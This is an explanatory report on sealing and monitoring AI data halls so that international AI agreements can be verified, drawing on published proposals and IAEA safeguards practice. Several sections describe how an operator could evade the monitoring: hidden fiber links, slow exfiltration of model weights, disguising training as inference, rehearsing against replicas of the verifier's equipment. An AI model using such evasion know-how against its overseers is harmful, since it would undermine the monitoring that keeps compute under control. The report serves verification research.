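# Sealed data halls: containing and monitoring AI compute at the level of the building

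## What it means to seal a data hall

A data center is a building or campus full of computers, and a data hall is one room in it that holds computing equipment. The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems need very large numbers of specialized chips, which are kept together in a fairly small number of these rooms. Anyone who wants to enforce a rule about AI can therefore try to enforce it there. Sealing a data hall means closing most of the ways in and out, monitoring the ones that have to stay open, and keeping a record good enough to convince an outsider that nothing inside has changed.

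### The room and its contents

The chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. A server holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and network ports. Servers slide into a rack, a cabinet somewhat taller than a person. One example is Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack that connects 72 GPUs. A pod is a group of racks wired to work as one unit.

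Two networks run through the hall. The back-end network connects the accelerators to one another and to storage, while the front-end network carries users' requests, the model's answers, files and administrators' logins. Back-end traffic is much heavier and tolerates less delay, so it is more expensive to monitor. Cankaya makes this point in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

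The racks are surrounded by ordinary industrial equipment. Heavy cables bring in electricity, with batteries and generators as backup in case the grid fails. Pipes carry cooling water, and chillers or towers outside release the heat. Optical fiber enters through ducts in the wall or floor. New racks and spare parts arrive at a loading dock, and broken parts leave through it. Technicians, guards, electricians, cleaners and the manufacturers' own engineers come and go.

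Even sites that are not among the biggest can involve thousands of racks. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) mentions plans for a 360-megawatt campus on the Indonesian island of Batam that would receive up to 170,000 GPUs. That is roughly 2,400 racks at 72 GPUs each, and about 2.1 kilowatts of site power per GPU.

### Operator, verifier and governed compute

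Proposals to seal data halls concern governed compute, meaning the hardware that a given law or agreement covers, rather than every server room. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months, which includes frontier development and mass deployment but excludes smaller work. It separates checking declared uses from searching for undeclared ones, and divides that search into accounting for known data centers and establishing that no hidden ones exist. A seal helps only with the data centers that the verifier already knows about.

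The operator is the company or state that owns and runs the facility. The verifier is the outside party that must be convinced the operator is following the rules. In the hardest case, which Cankaya assumes throughout, each is a government cooperating closely with all of its domestic companies. The operator may want to cheat, and the verifier may want to use inspections to steal the operator's models, code and training data. The boundary has to guard against both, and negotiators are unlikely to accept an inspection method that exposes the operator's secrets, however well it catches cheating. Domestic rules are easier, since a government checking a company on its own soil can also turn to its courts and police.

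### Five rules a seal might serve

In rough order of difficulty, the rules are:

1. Declared chips stay where they are.
2. Nobody adds chips.
3. No undeclared data links exist.
4. Model weights do not leave.
5. Forbidden training or use does not happen.

Keeping declared chips in place comes first because the verifier has physical objects to count, but people still get it wrong. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is under US investigation over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips. A government official who requested anonymity told Soeriaatmadja that Indonesian police searched its local subsidiary in 2026 and found server racks but no GPUs. The racks looked as if they had never been unpacked, and the official alleged that much of the hardware had gone on to China. Whole racks can also be moved. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026)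 concerns a GB300 NVL72 that turned up in a Shanghai data center. A verifier therefore has to count accelerators before trusting any seal.

Stopping someone from adding chips to a hall is harder than stopping them from removing chips, because every declared chip can be accounted for while undeclared ones run in the next row. The hall already has the power, cooling and network that smuggled chips would need, and they could be hidden in crates of legitimate parts. The verifier must therefore inspect what enters as well as what leaves.

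The verifier has to prove that there are no hidden links. This is difficult because a fiber is thinner than a shoelace and can run through a duct built for another purpose, and a radio transmitter doesn't need a duct.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. A thief can also divide the weights into small pieces and send them out slowly over a known network link. Copying the weights removes nothing from the hall, so a later inventory would not reveal the theft.

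Sealing a building is not enough to verify rules about training and use. Cankaya gives examples that rival states might agree on: developers report AI systems during and after training, nobody deploys a system that is not on an approved list, and nobody uses one for purposes such as fraud or help with biological weapons. The violation that Cankaya considers hardest to catch is the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, since the chips are declared and the weights are approved. Cankaya thinks the verifier needs evidence about each workload, not just totals such as the amount of computation in a training run or the split between training and use. Baker and colleagues likewise describe the common core of the problem as finding out what models, data and code the operator used. A sealed building can protect the instruments that might provide this evidence, and Cankaya treats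 physical security as a precondition for them.

### What crosses the boundary

Everything that enters or leaves a hall belongs to one of four groups: people, objects, data and utilities.

People who enter the hall can tamper with equipment, carry things in or out, and remember what they see. The objects that go in and out include new servers, failed drives, tools and rubbish. Data moves mostly over fiber, but a cheater could also use a covert channel, meaning any path that carries data around the declared and monitored links. The utilities are electricity, cooling water and air, and they get less attention than they deserve. The operator cannot interrupt them without shutting the hall down, and they pass through the wall, so a pipe or a power cable might carry a signal. But the verifier can also measure them. Baker and colleagues include power meters among the sensors that could show whether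 a hall's declared work accounts for the computing it appears to have done.

The four groups show where each rule could be broken. Chips enter and leave as objects, usually accompanied by people. Hidden links could run through data or, less obviously, utilities. Weights could leave through any of the four. Forbidden training need not cross the boundary if the data and code are already inside. The only outward sign may then be a pattern in the power draw, and permitted training could produce a similar one.

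A boundary at the building leaves far fewer things to protect than one at the chip or server. On the Batam figures, a verifier would have to secure the walls and openings of one campus instead of up to 170,000 accelerators. Rival governments can also agree on walls more easily, because they can inspect concrete without trusting anyone's chip factory. Baker and colleagues find that security features inside chips offer the most transparency into what the chips do, but they warn that untrusted suppliers pose severe problems and that states might have to replace insecure chips. Cankaya cites research in which a saboteur alters a chip's chemical doping during manufacture, a change that is almost undetectable with an electron microscope. The drawback of sealing a hall is that much more has to cross the boundary. A sealed server might stay shut for months, whereas a hall has shift changes, deliveries,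 repairs and an enormous flow of data. Nearly all of this is legitimate, and the verifier must pick out the rare crossing that is not.

### Containment, surveillance and seals

The vocabulary for this work comes from nuclear inspection. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of training slides, opens with an exercise. The class agrees on an item and puts it in a box, and the instructor, who is in the operator's position, takes the box home overnight. The trainees have to think of ways to be sure the next morning that nobody has removed, replaced or altered the item.

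Containment means the physical features of a building, container or piece of equipment that stop anyone from reaching or moving the items undetected. Surveillance is observation, by inspectors or instruments, that aims to detect movement and tampering. Both help maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that what the verifier checked has not changed since. They do not establish what was there to begin with. In nuclear practice, a separate discipline called accountancy does that, and a data hall would need its own initial count. If a camera fails or a seal comes back damaged, the record is broken and the verifier may have to count again.

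A tamper-indicating seal leaves a record of entry but does not prevent it, since pliers will cut a wire loop. Under Sandia National Laboratories' definition, anyone who wants access has to remove, damage or destroy the seal. The record is useful only if somebody checks it, and by then the violation may be over. A seal on a door also gives no information about the wall beside it. In its slides, Sandia stresses that containment matters as much as the seal, and asks how to verify a container that belongs to someone else. A data hall poses the same problem on a larger scale, because the operator ordered the walls, floors and ducts.

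Seals suit things that ought to stay shut, such as an emergency exit, an unused duct or a rack of spares. On a door that technicians use every day, a seal would show only that they had used it, so cameras and guards have to monitor that door instead. But Sandia's trainers advise that optical surveillance works best in storage areas, where the operator does little that an observer could mistake for a removal. In a hall under constant repair, technicians do much more that could be mistaken for one.

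### The covert adversary

Seals would be of little use against an opponent who does not care about being caught. The case for them assumes what cryptographers call a covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want anyone to find out. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) places this model between two older ones. A "semi-honest" party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, while a "malicious" party may do anything. Aumann and Lindell thought the covert model fairly described much of business, politics and diplomacy.

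Their definition uses a number ε, the deterrence factor, greater than 0 and at most 1. If a strategy can lead to a successful cheat with probability *p*, the honest parties detect it with probability at least ε × *p*. Cheating can still succeed. The guarantee concerns only the risk that goes with it, and designers can choose how much risk to pay for. In one of their protocols, one party sends ℓ scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens all but one to check them, while each bit of input goes out in *m* pieces. The deterrence factor is

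ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−*m*)).

Setting both ℓ and *m* to 3 gives one half, and setting both to 10 gives about nine tenths, so a fairly small amount of spot-checking produces a serious risk.

Cankaya applies the idea to AI facilities: cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, exceeds the expected gain. The chance of detection grows with each illicit entry. If each entry has only a 5 percent chance of being detected, independent of the others, a cheater who needs 50 entries will complete them all undetected with probability 0.95^50, or about 8 percent.

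That sum depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Cankaya notes that an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica of the verifier's equipment and use only the methods that prove reliable, in which case the fiftieth entry may be no riskier than the first. A broken seal also does not show whether the break was deliberate or accidental, and a cheater who can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear. But if the verifier treats every fault as cheating, false alarms will wreck the agreement. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on a procedure for escalating an investigation until it establishes whether the cause was error or malice.

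An operator caught cheating may still keep what it gained. Aumann and Lindell give a stricter version of their definition in which a detected cheater learns nothing, and they compare the weaker version to letting a bank robber keep the money. A sealed hall mostly provides the weaker version. If an inspector finds a cut seal a month late, the operator has already had a month of computing, and any copied weights cannot be taken back. Deterrence should therefore work better against violations that take weeks of effort than against a single theft valuable enough to be worth the scandal. It will not work on a state that has decided to expel the inspectors and continue openly.

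### Practice so far

As of December 2026, no public record shows an AI data hall under seal or continuous watch on behalf of a foreign verifier. An undisclosed arrangement could exist, since the detailed terms of chip export licenses are often confidential. The nearest public case is much more limited: American agents, together with Singaporean law enforcement officials, carried out an on-site check at Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive, according to the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Such a visit provides no continuity of knowledge after the inspectors leave. Seventeen months later, Megaspeed had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

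Diplomacy has not gone further. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury secretary's account of that agreement, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), includes no terms for inspection. Washington's newest control on foreign data centers is a licensing requirement. Since November 19, 2026, advanced chips have needed a license if they go to data centers that provide significant computing to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

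The technology is also at an early stage. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies they survey still need to be built or stress-tested. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by researchers from both countries and elsewhere, calls for more research and testing of mechanisms that vary in maturity.

There is no sealed hall to study, so the evidence has to come from neighboring fields, each of which fits only in part. Paper designs show what engineers believe is possible. Nuclear and missile inspections show how rival states have behaved at each other's sites over many years, although data can leave a site through a fiber-optic cable and uranium can't. Standards for secure buildings show what it takes to keep secrets in a room, but usually one much smaller than a data hall, with far less power and cooling. Laboratory measurements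 can show how much data leaks through a wall or a cable, and repair records from working clusters can show how often someone has to open the door. For now, we can only calculate what a hall could compute undetected.

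## Published proposals for monitoring whole AI facilities

Designs for monitoring whole AI facilities exist so far only on paper. All of them require someone to guard the hardware physically, but they differ on how much the guarding should achieve. Some would make the building the main safeguard, because there is no AI chip that rival states could both trust. Others would guard the building mainly to protect monitoring devices on its network cables. Still others would have the chips report on themselves instead, because inspecting buildings takes a lot of people.

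In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) used published research and informal interviews with experts to compare ten ways to detect unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers. They thought inspectors could assess the size of a data center but would probably also need chips that log their own activity to catch a forbidden training run.

### The building as the main safeguard

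*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the most direct case for relying on the building. It compares two ways to track AI chips. In the first, each chip reports its own location, which Scher and Thiergart think is at least two years away. Chips sign these reports with a secret key, so a state that extracted the key could fake the location. In the second, which is low-tech, states declare their data centers, and inspectors visit and look for a random sample of the declared chips. If visits would be too infrequent to catch someone moving chips in between, the inspectors leave cameras and perimeter controls behind. Scher and Thiergart consider this second approach technically feasible today.

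Scher and Thiergart propose two measures at building level. The first is portal monitoring, in which everything that enters or leaves passes through openings that both sides watch. They expect ordinary fences and cameras to be enough, provided both sides can see the footage, and they cite the inspection rules of the START nuclear treaty as a precedent. The second is monitoring inside the hall, where inspectors would most likely install their own cameras and point them at the chips to show that nobody removes, adds or modifies any.

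Cameras could also help enforce a rule about how chips are used. Suppose a pod of 128 chips has fast links inside it and only slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry text answers to users, but they cannot carry gradients, the numerical corrections that chips exchange during training, quickly enough for many pods to train one model together. Inspectors would check the network equipment once, then use cameras to confirm that nobody had rewired it. This is the best argument for making the building the main safeguard, because inspectors can check the cabling without ever seeing the operator's code. However, the slow links could block permitted work that involves images or video, and a new training method that needs less communication could get around the limits.

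Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of portal monitoring "High", meaning that they know of no major technological hurdle, and estimate that it would take less than two years to design and install. All their ratings assume political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks, but worldwide. They call these assumptions "very optimistic", describe the estimates as quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them. The rating therefore reflects whether portal monitoring can be built, not whether it would catch a determined state or whether any state would agree to it. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the work, written for general readers, inspections and cameras could begin almost immediately, but the parties would need a tighter and more detailed agreement because inspectors must get inside.

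The rating also applies to the theft of chips, not of models. Scher and Thiergart leave joint monitoring of network traffic out of that part of their analysis. They think an auditor could easily confirm that a site can prevent chip theft, but would find it harder to confirm the much stronger security that model weights need.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs of more than 10^22. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators together outside a monitored facility. If each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach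 the banned size, but only a week to reach the monitored one. The hardware limit is low by current standards, since a single GB300 NVL72 rack would exceed it several times over.

The draft uses outside signs, such as electricity consumption, to help find chips. To establish what the chips are doing, inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to them. Scher and colleagues think this access is likely to be necessary for robust verification. Scher and Thiergart had already explained why measurements such as power draw and network traffic give only clues. An operator could run training 20 percent more slowly to make it resemble inference, the everyday use of a finished model, and a state could easily tolerate the delay. They propose that an inspector read the code once while measuring the power draw of chips doing approved work, then look for departures from that baseline. Measurements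 from the perimeter are even less detailed because they combine the activity of everything in the building.

Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They also say that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

### The building as protection for network taps

The building has a smaller but still essential role in Cankaya's 2026 design. For three decades, arms-control researchers have tried to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, but according to Cankaya they have failed with all but extremely simple chips. The design therefore does not need a mutually trusted chip. Network taps copy the traffic between the servers and the outside world and send the verifier only hashes, short fingerprints that reveal nothing about the content, while the operator keeps the data.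 The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data for checking in an isolated room on the site.

Random checks are powerful if the record is complete. When a fraction *p* of the records is bad, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one bad record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A verifier who makes 300 checks and finds nothing wrong can be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of the traffic breaks the rules. With 3,000 checks, the figure is 0.1 percent. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay that explains Cankaya's design to a wider audience and names it the "Glass Perimeter", estimates this limit by dividing three by the number of clean checks. The size of the data center does not affect the result. But the verifier can only sample traffic that went through a tap. If the operator has hidden an extra fiber, every check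 may come back clean while the forbidden work continues over that fiber. The guards and cameras are there to keep traffic from bypassing the taps, so that the record is complete.

Cankaya divides the physical work according to how much trust each item deserves.

| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Watched continuously | People who enter or leave, and the devices they touch; suspicious radio or sound from the servers; the cabling of taps and sensors; the outside perimeter |
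| Inspected by random sample | The optical and other analog parts that control where data can flow; the sensors that guard against covert signals; who made each monitoring device; any seals |
| Never trusted, even after inspection | Chips made or assembled outside the relying party's own country; foreign software that nobody can formally verify |

Cankaya does not want seals, which are inspected only occasionally, to be the only defense against tampering. Cankaya assumes that cameras, sensors or even vetted guards will watch the equipment for as long as it is in use, and doubts that hardware will soon be able to prove by itself that a highly capable state has not tampered with it.

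These are one engineer's assertions, based on research and conversations with security experts, and Cankaya published them to attract corrections. Some of the requirements are in tension. Cankaya wants to eliminate manual inspection wherever possible, but the system depends on people and cameras watching the hall. The whole retrofit should cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so taps, sensors, cameras and guards together would have to cost less than about $3,000 per chip, and ideally less than about $300. Cankaya also leaves open how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and whether the verifier should have some presence in or near the facility.

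Taps, like seals, do not help with data centers that the verifier does not know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which gives a more detailed design for a tap that neither side has to trust, excludes undeclared hardware from its scope. A reader raised the problem in the comments on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, the version of Cankaya's paper on the web forum LessWrong. Cankaya agreed that it was very important but thought the solutions were more political than technical.

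A stronger objection on the forum concerns false alarms. Cankaya suggests that AI "inspector agents" could read the sampled work and flag forbidden uses. If they often flag innocent work, a cheater can hide among the false alarms until the verifier stops taking them seriously. A third reader argued for starting now with much cruder, cheap perimeter defenses that use data cloud companies already collect, with the modest aim of deciding when to send an inspector. This is a decent case for building-level monitoring, even if it can never establish what a chip computed.

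Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford. They assume that developers will be able to spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms will quickly increase what a given number of chips can do, that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover this work too. One of their schemes would put narrow-purpose verification devices in data centers and send sensitive checks to a separate data center that both sides have verified.

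Harack and colleagues think states can already verify some agreements with existing hardware, such as a joint project that pools AI resources, because members can see how the project uses those resources. They judge that states can't yet verify rules on what a data center computes, but could after five years of serious effort. They base these judgments on analysis of existing technology and earlier treaties rather than a trial.

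### The chip as the main safeguard

Monitoring buildings becomes harder if training is spread across many sites, because each small site would need its own perimeter, cameras and inspectors. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. Keeping two guards at one door around the clock takes eight or nine people working ordinary weeks, so guarding one door at every one of those sites would take more than 4,000 guards. Monitoring large sites also encourages cheaters to use small ones.

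Safeguards built into a chip move with it. Scher and Thiergart write that if these safeguards were secure enough, a verifier might not even have to know where the chips were. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors in the building, but they want their coalition to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips because finer control would permit more safe uses with fewer inspections.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They do not count the building as a layer. A tamper-evident camera could play a supporting role by watching the space around the chips, and protection inside the chips would add redundancy. Unless the security features are fully tamper-proof, inspectors would still have to visit and check a random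 selection of chips for tampering.

Baker and colleagues based the six layers on a literature review and 18 interviews with specialists in computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations. They asked the specialists to point out errors and omissions or to answer narrow technical questions. They found a plausible response to every implementation problem they identified, but expect that cheaters could get around the chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people could provide some assurance sooner.

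They also argue that a sensible cheater will exploit whichever part of the system is least likely to detect the violation, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest part. This applies to every proposal for a sealed hall. Better cameras in a declared hall, for example, add little if the same state can easily hide another.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025), a short conference talk, proposes combining chip-level and building-level monitoring. Many processors already support attestation, which lets an outsider verify that a device is genuine and has the latest security updates. Some also let an outsider verify what code is running in a protected area. Aarne would extend attestation to the whole data center and combine it with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable records of who entered. Cameras can show who has opened a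 server's case, which attestation doesn't, but attestation is still needed to verify what code is running.

Aarne's best point may be that companies might pay for some of the equipment long before any treaty, because customers and regulators would also like proof that a data center is secure. However, the technology exists only as separate pieces, and nobody has agreed on standards for joining them. Aarne notes that without precise standards, a government has nothing to mandate and states have nothing definite to agree on.

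The main weakness of relying on the chip is how long it would take. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Ansari based the grades on published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The mechanisms that treaties need most are the least mature. They include chips that meter their own computation, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement inside the hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centers. Even if work had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, enough chips would be in place in late 2031 at the earliest. The gatehouse that Scher and Thiergart describe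 would take less than two years.

Ansari rates cruder methods higher. Power monitoring can already be used to spot large computing loads, but no published study gives its false-alarm rate. Software that distinguishes AI training from other work has reached 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Even at 95 percent accuracy, the software would mislabel about 500 of every 10,000 jobs. Ansari thinks governance hardware should meet the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which requires that tampering leave evidence but not that it be impossible. That standard makes chips easier to build but leaves more work for the people who have to look for the evidence.

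### Cameras and inspectors as spies

An operator can reasonably object that foreign inspectors could act as spies. A camera aimed at the racks also records how the operator has wired the cluster, which suppliers it uses and when the guards change shifts. An inspector can remember much of this after leaving. Wasil and colleagues expected on-site inspections to raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own draft treaty. Harack and colleagues call the problem the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that would prove compliance may also make the state less safe.

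One reply is to keep the raw records on site. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the facility, even encrypted, and the verifier's radio and sound sensors send out only an alarm. Camera footage could also stay in the building, and the verifier would take away only hashes of the recordings, which would reveal any later alteration. The verifier would lose some speed and independence, because the operator could delay access to footage or claim that a disk had failed. Cankaya counts missing network data as a failed check, and footage would need a similar rule. On-site storage is also hard to reconcile with Aarne's proposal, in which third parties have access to the cameras.

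As a second reply, Cankaya suggests that the operator could insist on inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another. This should make it harder for an intelligence service to use an inspector to plant a device or copy a file, but it doesn't limit what the whole team can legitimately see.

The third reply is to run the checks in an isolated room inside the operator's own data center, on at least three sets of computers. The operator, the verifier and a third party would each trust one set. All the sets would receive the same data, and an answer would leave the room only if they agreed on it. The operator would see a copy of everything that went out.

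A malicious machine could still pass one bit of information to the verifier by deliberately giving a wrong answer and causing a disagreement. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on how many such faults they will tolerate. Cankaya thinks even a leak of a few bits could matter in this room, because the verifier's own programmable machines would be working on the operator's model weights and customer data. Each additional room is another place where secrets could escape, but with fewer rooms, operators would have to send their secrets to a shared one.

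The verifier can also ask for less information. A guard checking crates for chips or an inspector checking the speed of a cable doesn't need to see any code. Baker and colleagues point out that a list of who owns which data centers is much less sensitive than a record of what the chips did. Such a list could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. Inspectors then see less on the way in, although distance doesn't protect military secrets on the servers themselves.

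Together, the replies protect data better than they protect the building, because an engineer can check what passes through a fiber but nobody can check what an inspector remembers. They might be good enough for a company worried about its model weights, but probably not for an intelligence agency that uses the same hall.

### What paper designs and interviews cannot show

The ratings by Scher and Thiergart, Ansari, and Harack and colleagues are judgments about whether people could build and agree to a proposed mechanism, not measurements of how well it works. Deterrence depends on the probability that an operator bringing 500 undeclared chips into a guarded hall would be caught, and on how many false alarms the guards would have to investigate each month, but none of these works measures either.

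Interviews can also miss attacks. Experts can recognize mistakes and recall known attacks, which is roughly what Baker and colleagues asked their 18 interviewees to do. But they would not raise an attack that none of them had thought of, and those who know of one from classified work may not be free to mention it. Cankaya suspects that the published research on this kind of security is only a small part of what exists.

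Agreement among the proposals is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people worked on several of them. Aaron Scher co-wrote both MIRI studies and is an author of the Oxford report, as is Onni Aarne. Miles Brundage co-wrote the Oxford report and the study by Baker and colleagues. Scher and Mauricio Baker gave Cankaya feedback on an earlier draft. They are well qualified to judge, but their agreement that cameras would help should count as closer to one opinion than to five independent ones.

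Cankaya, like Baker and colleagues, calls for red teaming, in which a team tests the defenses by trying to cheat them. For a sealed hall, that would mean giving the team some spare accelerators, a delivery schedule and several months, and seeing how many chips it could get past the guards and into a working rack.

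## The safeguards record: how nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras

The closest long-running precedent for a sealed data hall is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors have used seals since the 1960s, and later cameras, to check on governments that might want to deceive them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA confirm that they are not diverting uranium or plutonium from civilian use into bombs. These checks are called safeguards. In June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

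Inspectors' main method is still accountancy, in which they measure the nuclear material and compare the result with the operator's records. Bernd Richter's *Containment and Surveillance – Status and Perspectives*, a history and survey of the equipment, describes seals and cameras as auxiliary to this. They let an inspector keep relying on an earlier measurement instead of repeating it.

### From the cooling pond to the sealed silo

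The simplest use of seals and cameras is at a dry store for spent nuclear fuel. Spent fuel is hot and dangerously radioactive when it leaves the reactor, so the operator keeps it underwater for about five years and then moves it to the dry store, normally within a few kilometers. The fuel contains plutonium, so inspectors want to be sure that all of it stays in the store.

Inspectors verify the fuel first, while they can still see it. They count the fuel assemblies in the pond and look for Cherenkov light, the faint blue glow that spent fuel gives off underwater. The IAEA has authorized a partly autonomous robot that does this more accurately and exposes staff to less radiation.

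Inspectors then have to keep track of the fuel while it is moved to storage. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) describes how the operator loads the fuel into a shielded cask with a neutron detector mounted on it. The detector logs the radiation so that inspectors can tell whether anyone altered the contents on the way, and it can run on battery power for up to eight weeks. At the storage site, gamma-ray detectors and cameras record the transfer of the fuel into a silo.

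Next, the operator closes the container, and an inspector fits a seal across the lid so that nobody can lift it without disturbing the seal. If the operator welds the container shut, inspectors can map the weld's surface with a laser and scan it again later to look for changes. Cameras in tamper-indicating cases cover the storage area and every point through which fuel could leave.

Some months later, the inspectors return. They check that each seal is intact and is the same one they left, review the images, and compare them with the activities the operator reported. If everything agrees, they accept the original measurement and leave the container shut. If a seal is damaged or a camera failed to record for a few days, and no other evidence resolves the question, they have to measure the fuel again.

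### Passive and electronic seals

A passive seal has no power supply, and inspectors can tell whether it has been opened only by examining it. The IAEA's most common one is a metal cap. Each cap has a number and unique markings on its inner surfaces, which staff record before issuing it. At the next visit, the inspector fits a new cap and takes the old one back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the markings with the record. Fournier put the number of caps handled this way at about 16,000 a year. A forgery might go undetected until the cap reached Vienna. The IAEA is gradually replacing the cap with a passive seal that inspectors can verify on the spot.

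Inspectors can already check another passive seal, called COBRA, without removing it. It uses a cable of many optical fibers, with both ends inside the body of the seal. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibers at random, so light shone through the cable forms a pattern unique to that seal. The inspector photographs the pattern and compares the photograph with one taken when the seal was installed.

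A typical electronic seal sends pulses of light around a fiber loop at short intervals and stores the date, time and length of every opening in encrypted memory. Inspectors can read the seal remotely and link it to a camera. The IAEA also lets operators and national authorities attach and detach some electronic seals themselves, and inspectors later compare the log with the work the operator declared. This arrangement is more useful for a data hall than any passive seal, because technicians could open a sealed server for repair without waiting for an inspector. The log would show when they opened it and for how long, but not what they did inside.

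The IAEA has begun to monitor whole rooms with a laser curtain, which detects anything that enters a defined space, so inspectors don't have to seal every cask. By the end of 2024, it had installed curtains at five facilities in four states. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a plan for developing new equipment, also proposed testing short-wavelength radar that might detect intrusion into small rooms and cabinets. A server rack is also a cabinet, but it is full of fans and cables, and the plan does not cover server racks.

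### Images, triggers and transmission

The cameras take still pictures at intervals ranging from one second to ten minutes or more. Still pictures use less battery power than video and are easier to review. A fuel store can use long intervals because moving a heavy container requires a crane and takes a long time. Someone could wheel a server past a camera in a few seconds, so a data hall would need much shorter intervals.

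Shorter intervals produce far more pictures. Over a three-month absence, a camera that takes one picture every ten minutes collects about 13,000, while one that takes a picture every second collects almost 8 million. To reduce the load, designers can have the camera record only when something in the scene changes. Richter reports that such triggers can cut the material to as little as one-twentieth in places where little happens. In a working data hall, ordinary repairs would set off the trigger all day.

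Software can do some of the work of reviewing camera images. The IAEA has authorized image analysis based on deep learning at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency reports that this has substantially reduced the time inspectors spend on review. This analysis would be harder in a data hall, where the software would have to distinguish a technician replacing a failed accelerator from one adding an undeclared accelerator.

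Inspectors also need to know that the pictures are genuine. According to Fournier, three layers of cryptography protect the images from the current generation of cameras, so that nobody can read or alter them unnoticed. A protected core inside the camera holds the cryptographic secrets and the optical sensor, and has its own tamper detection. These measures prove that an image came from a particular camera, but not that the camera was pointing at the right place.

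Early inspectors had to collect film, and Richter recounts that some developed it in hotel bathtubs. Many systems can now send encrypted data straight to IAEA offices, so inspectors don't have to collect it and faulty equipment is found sooner. Remote transmission has been useful in Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access to some facilities. The IAEA says cameras, seals and unattended sensors have played a vital role in maintaining continuity of knowledge there. But Ukraine wants the system to work, and a host country that didn't want this could cut the connection.

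Sending pictures abroad would be harder to accept at a data hall than at a nuclear site, and it would break Cankaya's rule that confidential data stays on site. A verifier might have to view the pictures on site and receive only a remote signal that the cameras were running and their storage was intact.

### When nobody can measure again

The procedure depends on being able to repeat the measurement if the evidence is inconclusive. This can be very difficult at a dry store. Richter notes that operators put fuel into thick-walled casks for long-term storage and do not intend to open them for periodic stocktaking. Reopening a cask would be slow, expensive and hazardous.

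The IAEA uses dual containment and surveillance, in which two systems cover each plausible way of removing the fuel. The systems work on different principles so that a single fault or trick shouldn't defeat both. They could be a seal on the lid and a camera on the crane, or two different kinds of seal. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved a dual system for a dry store in Brazil.

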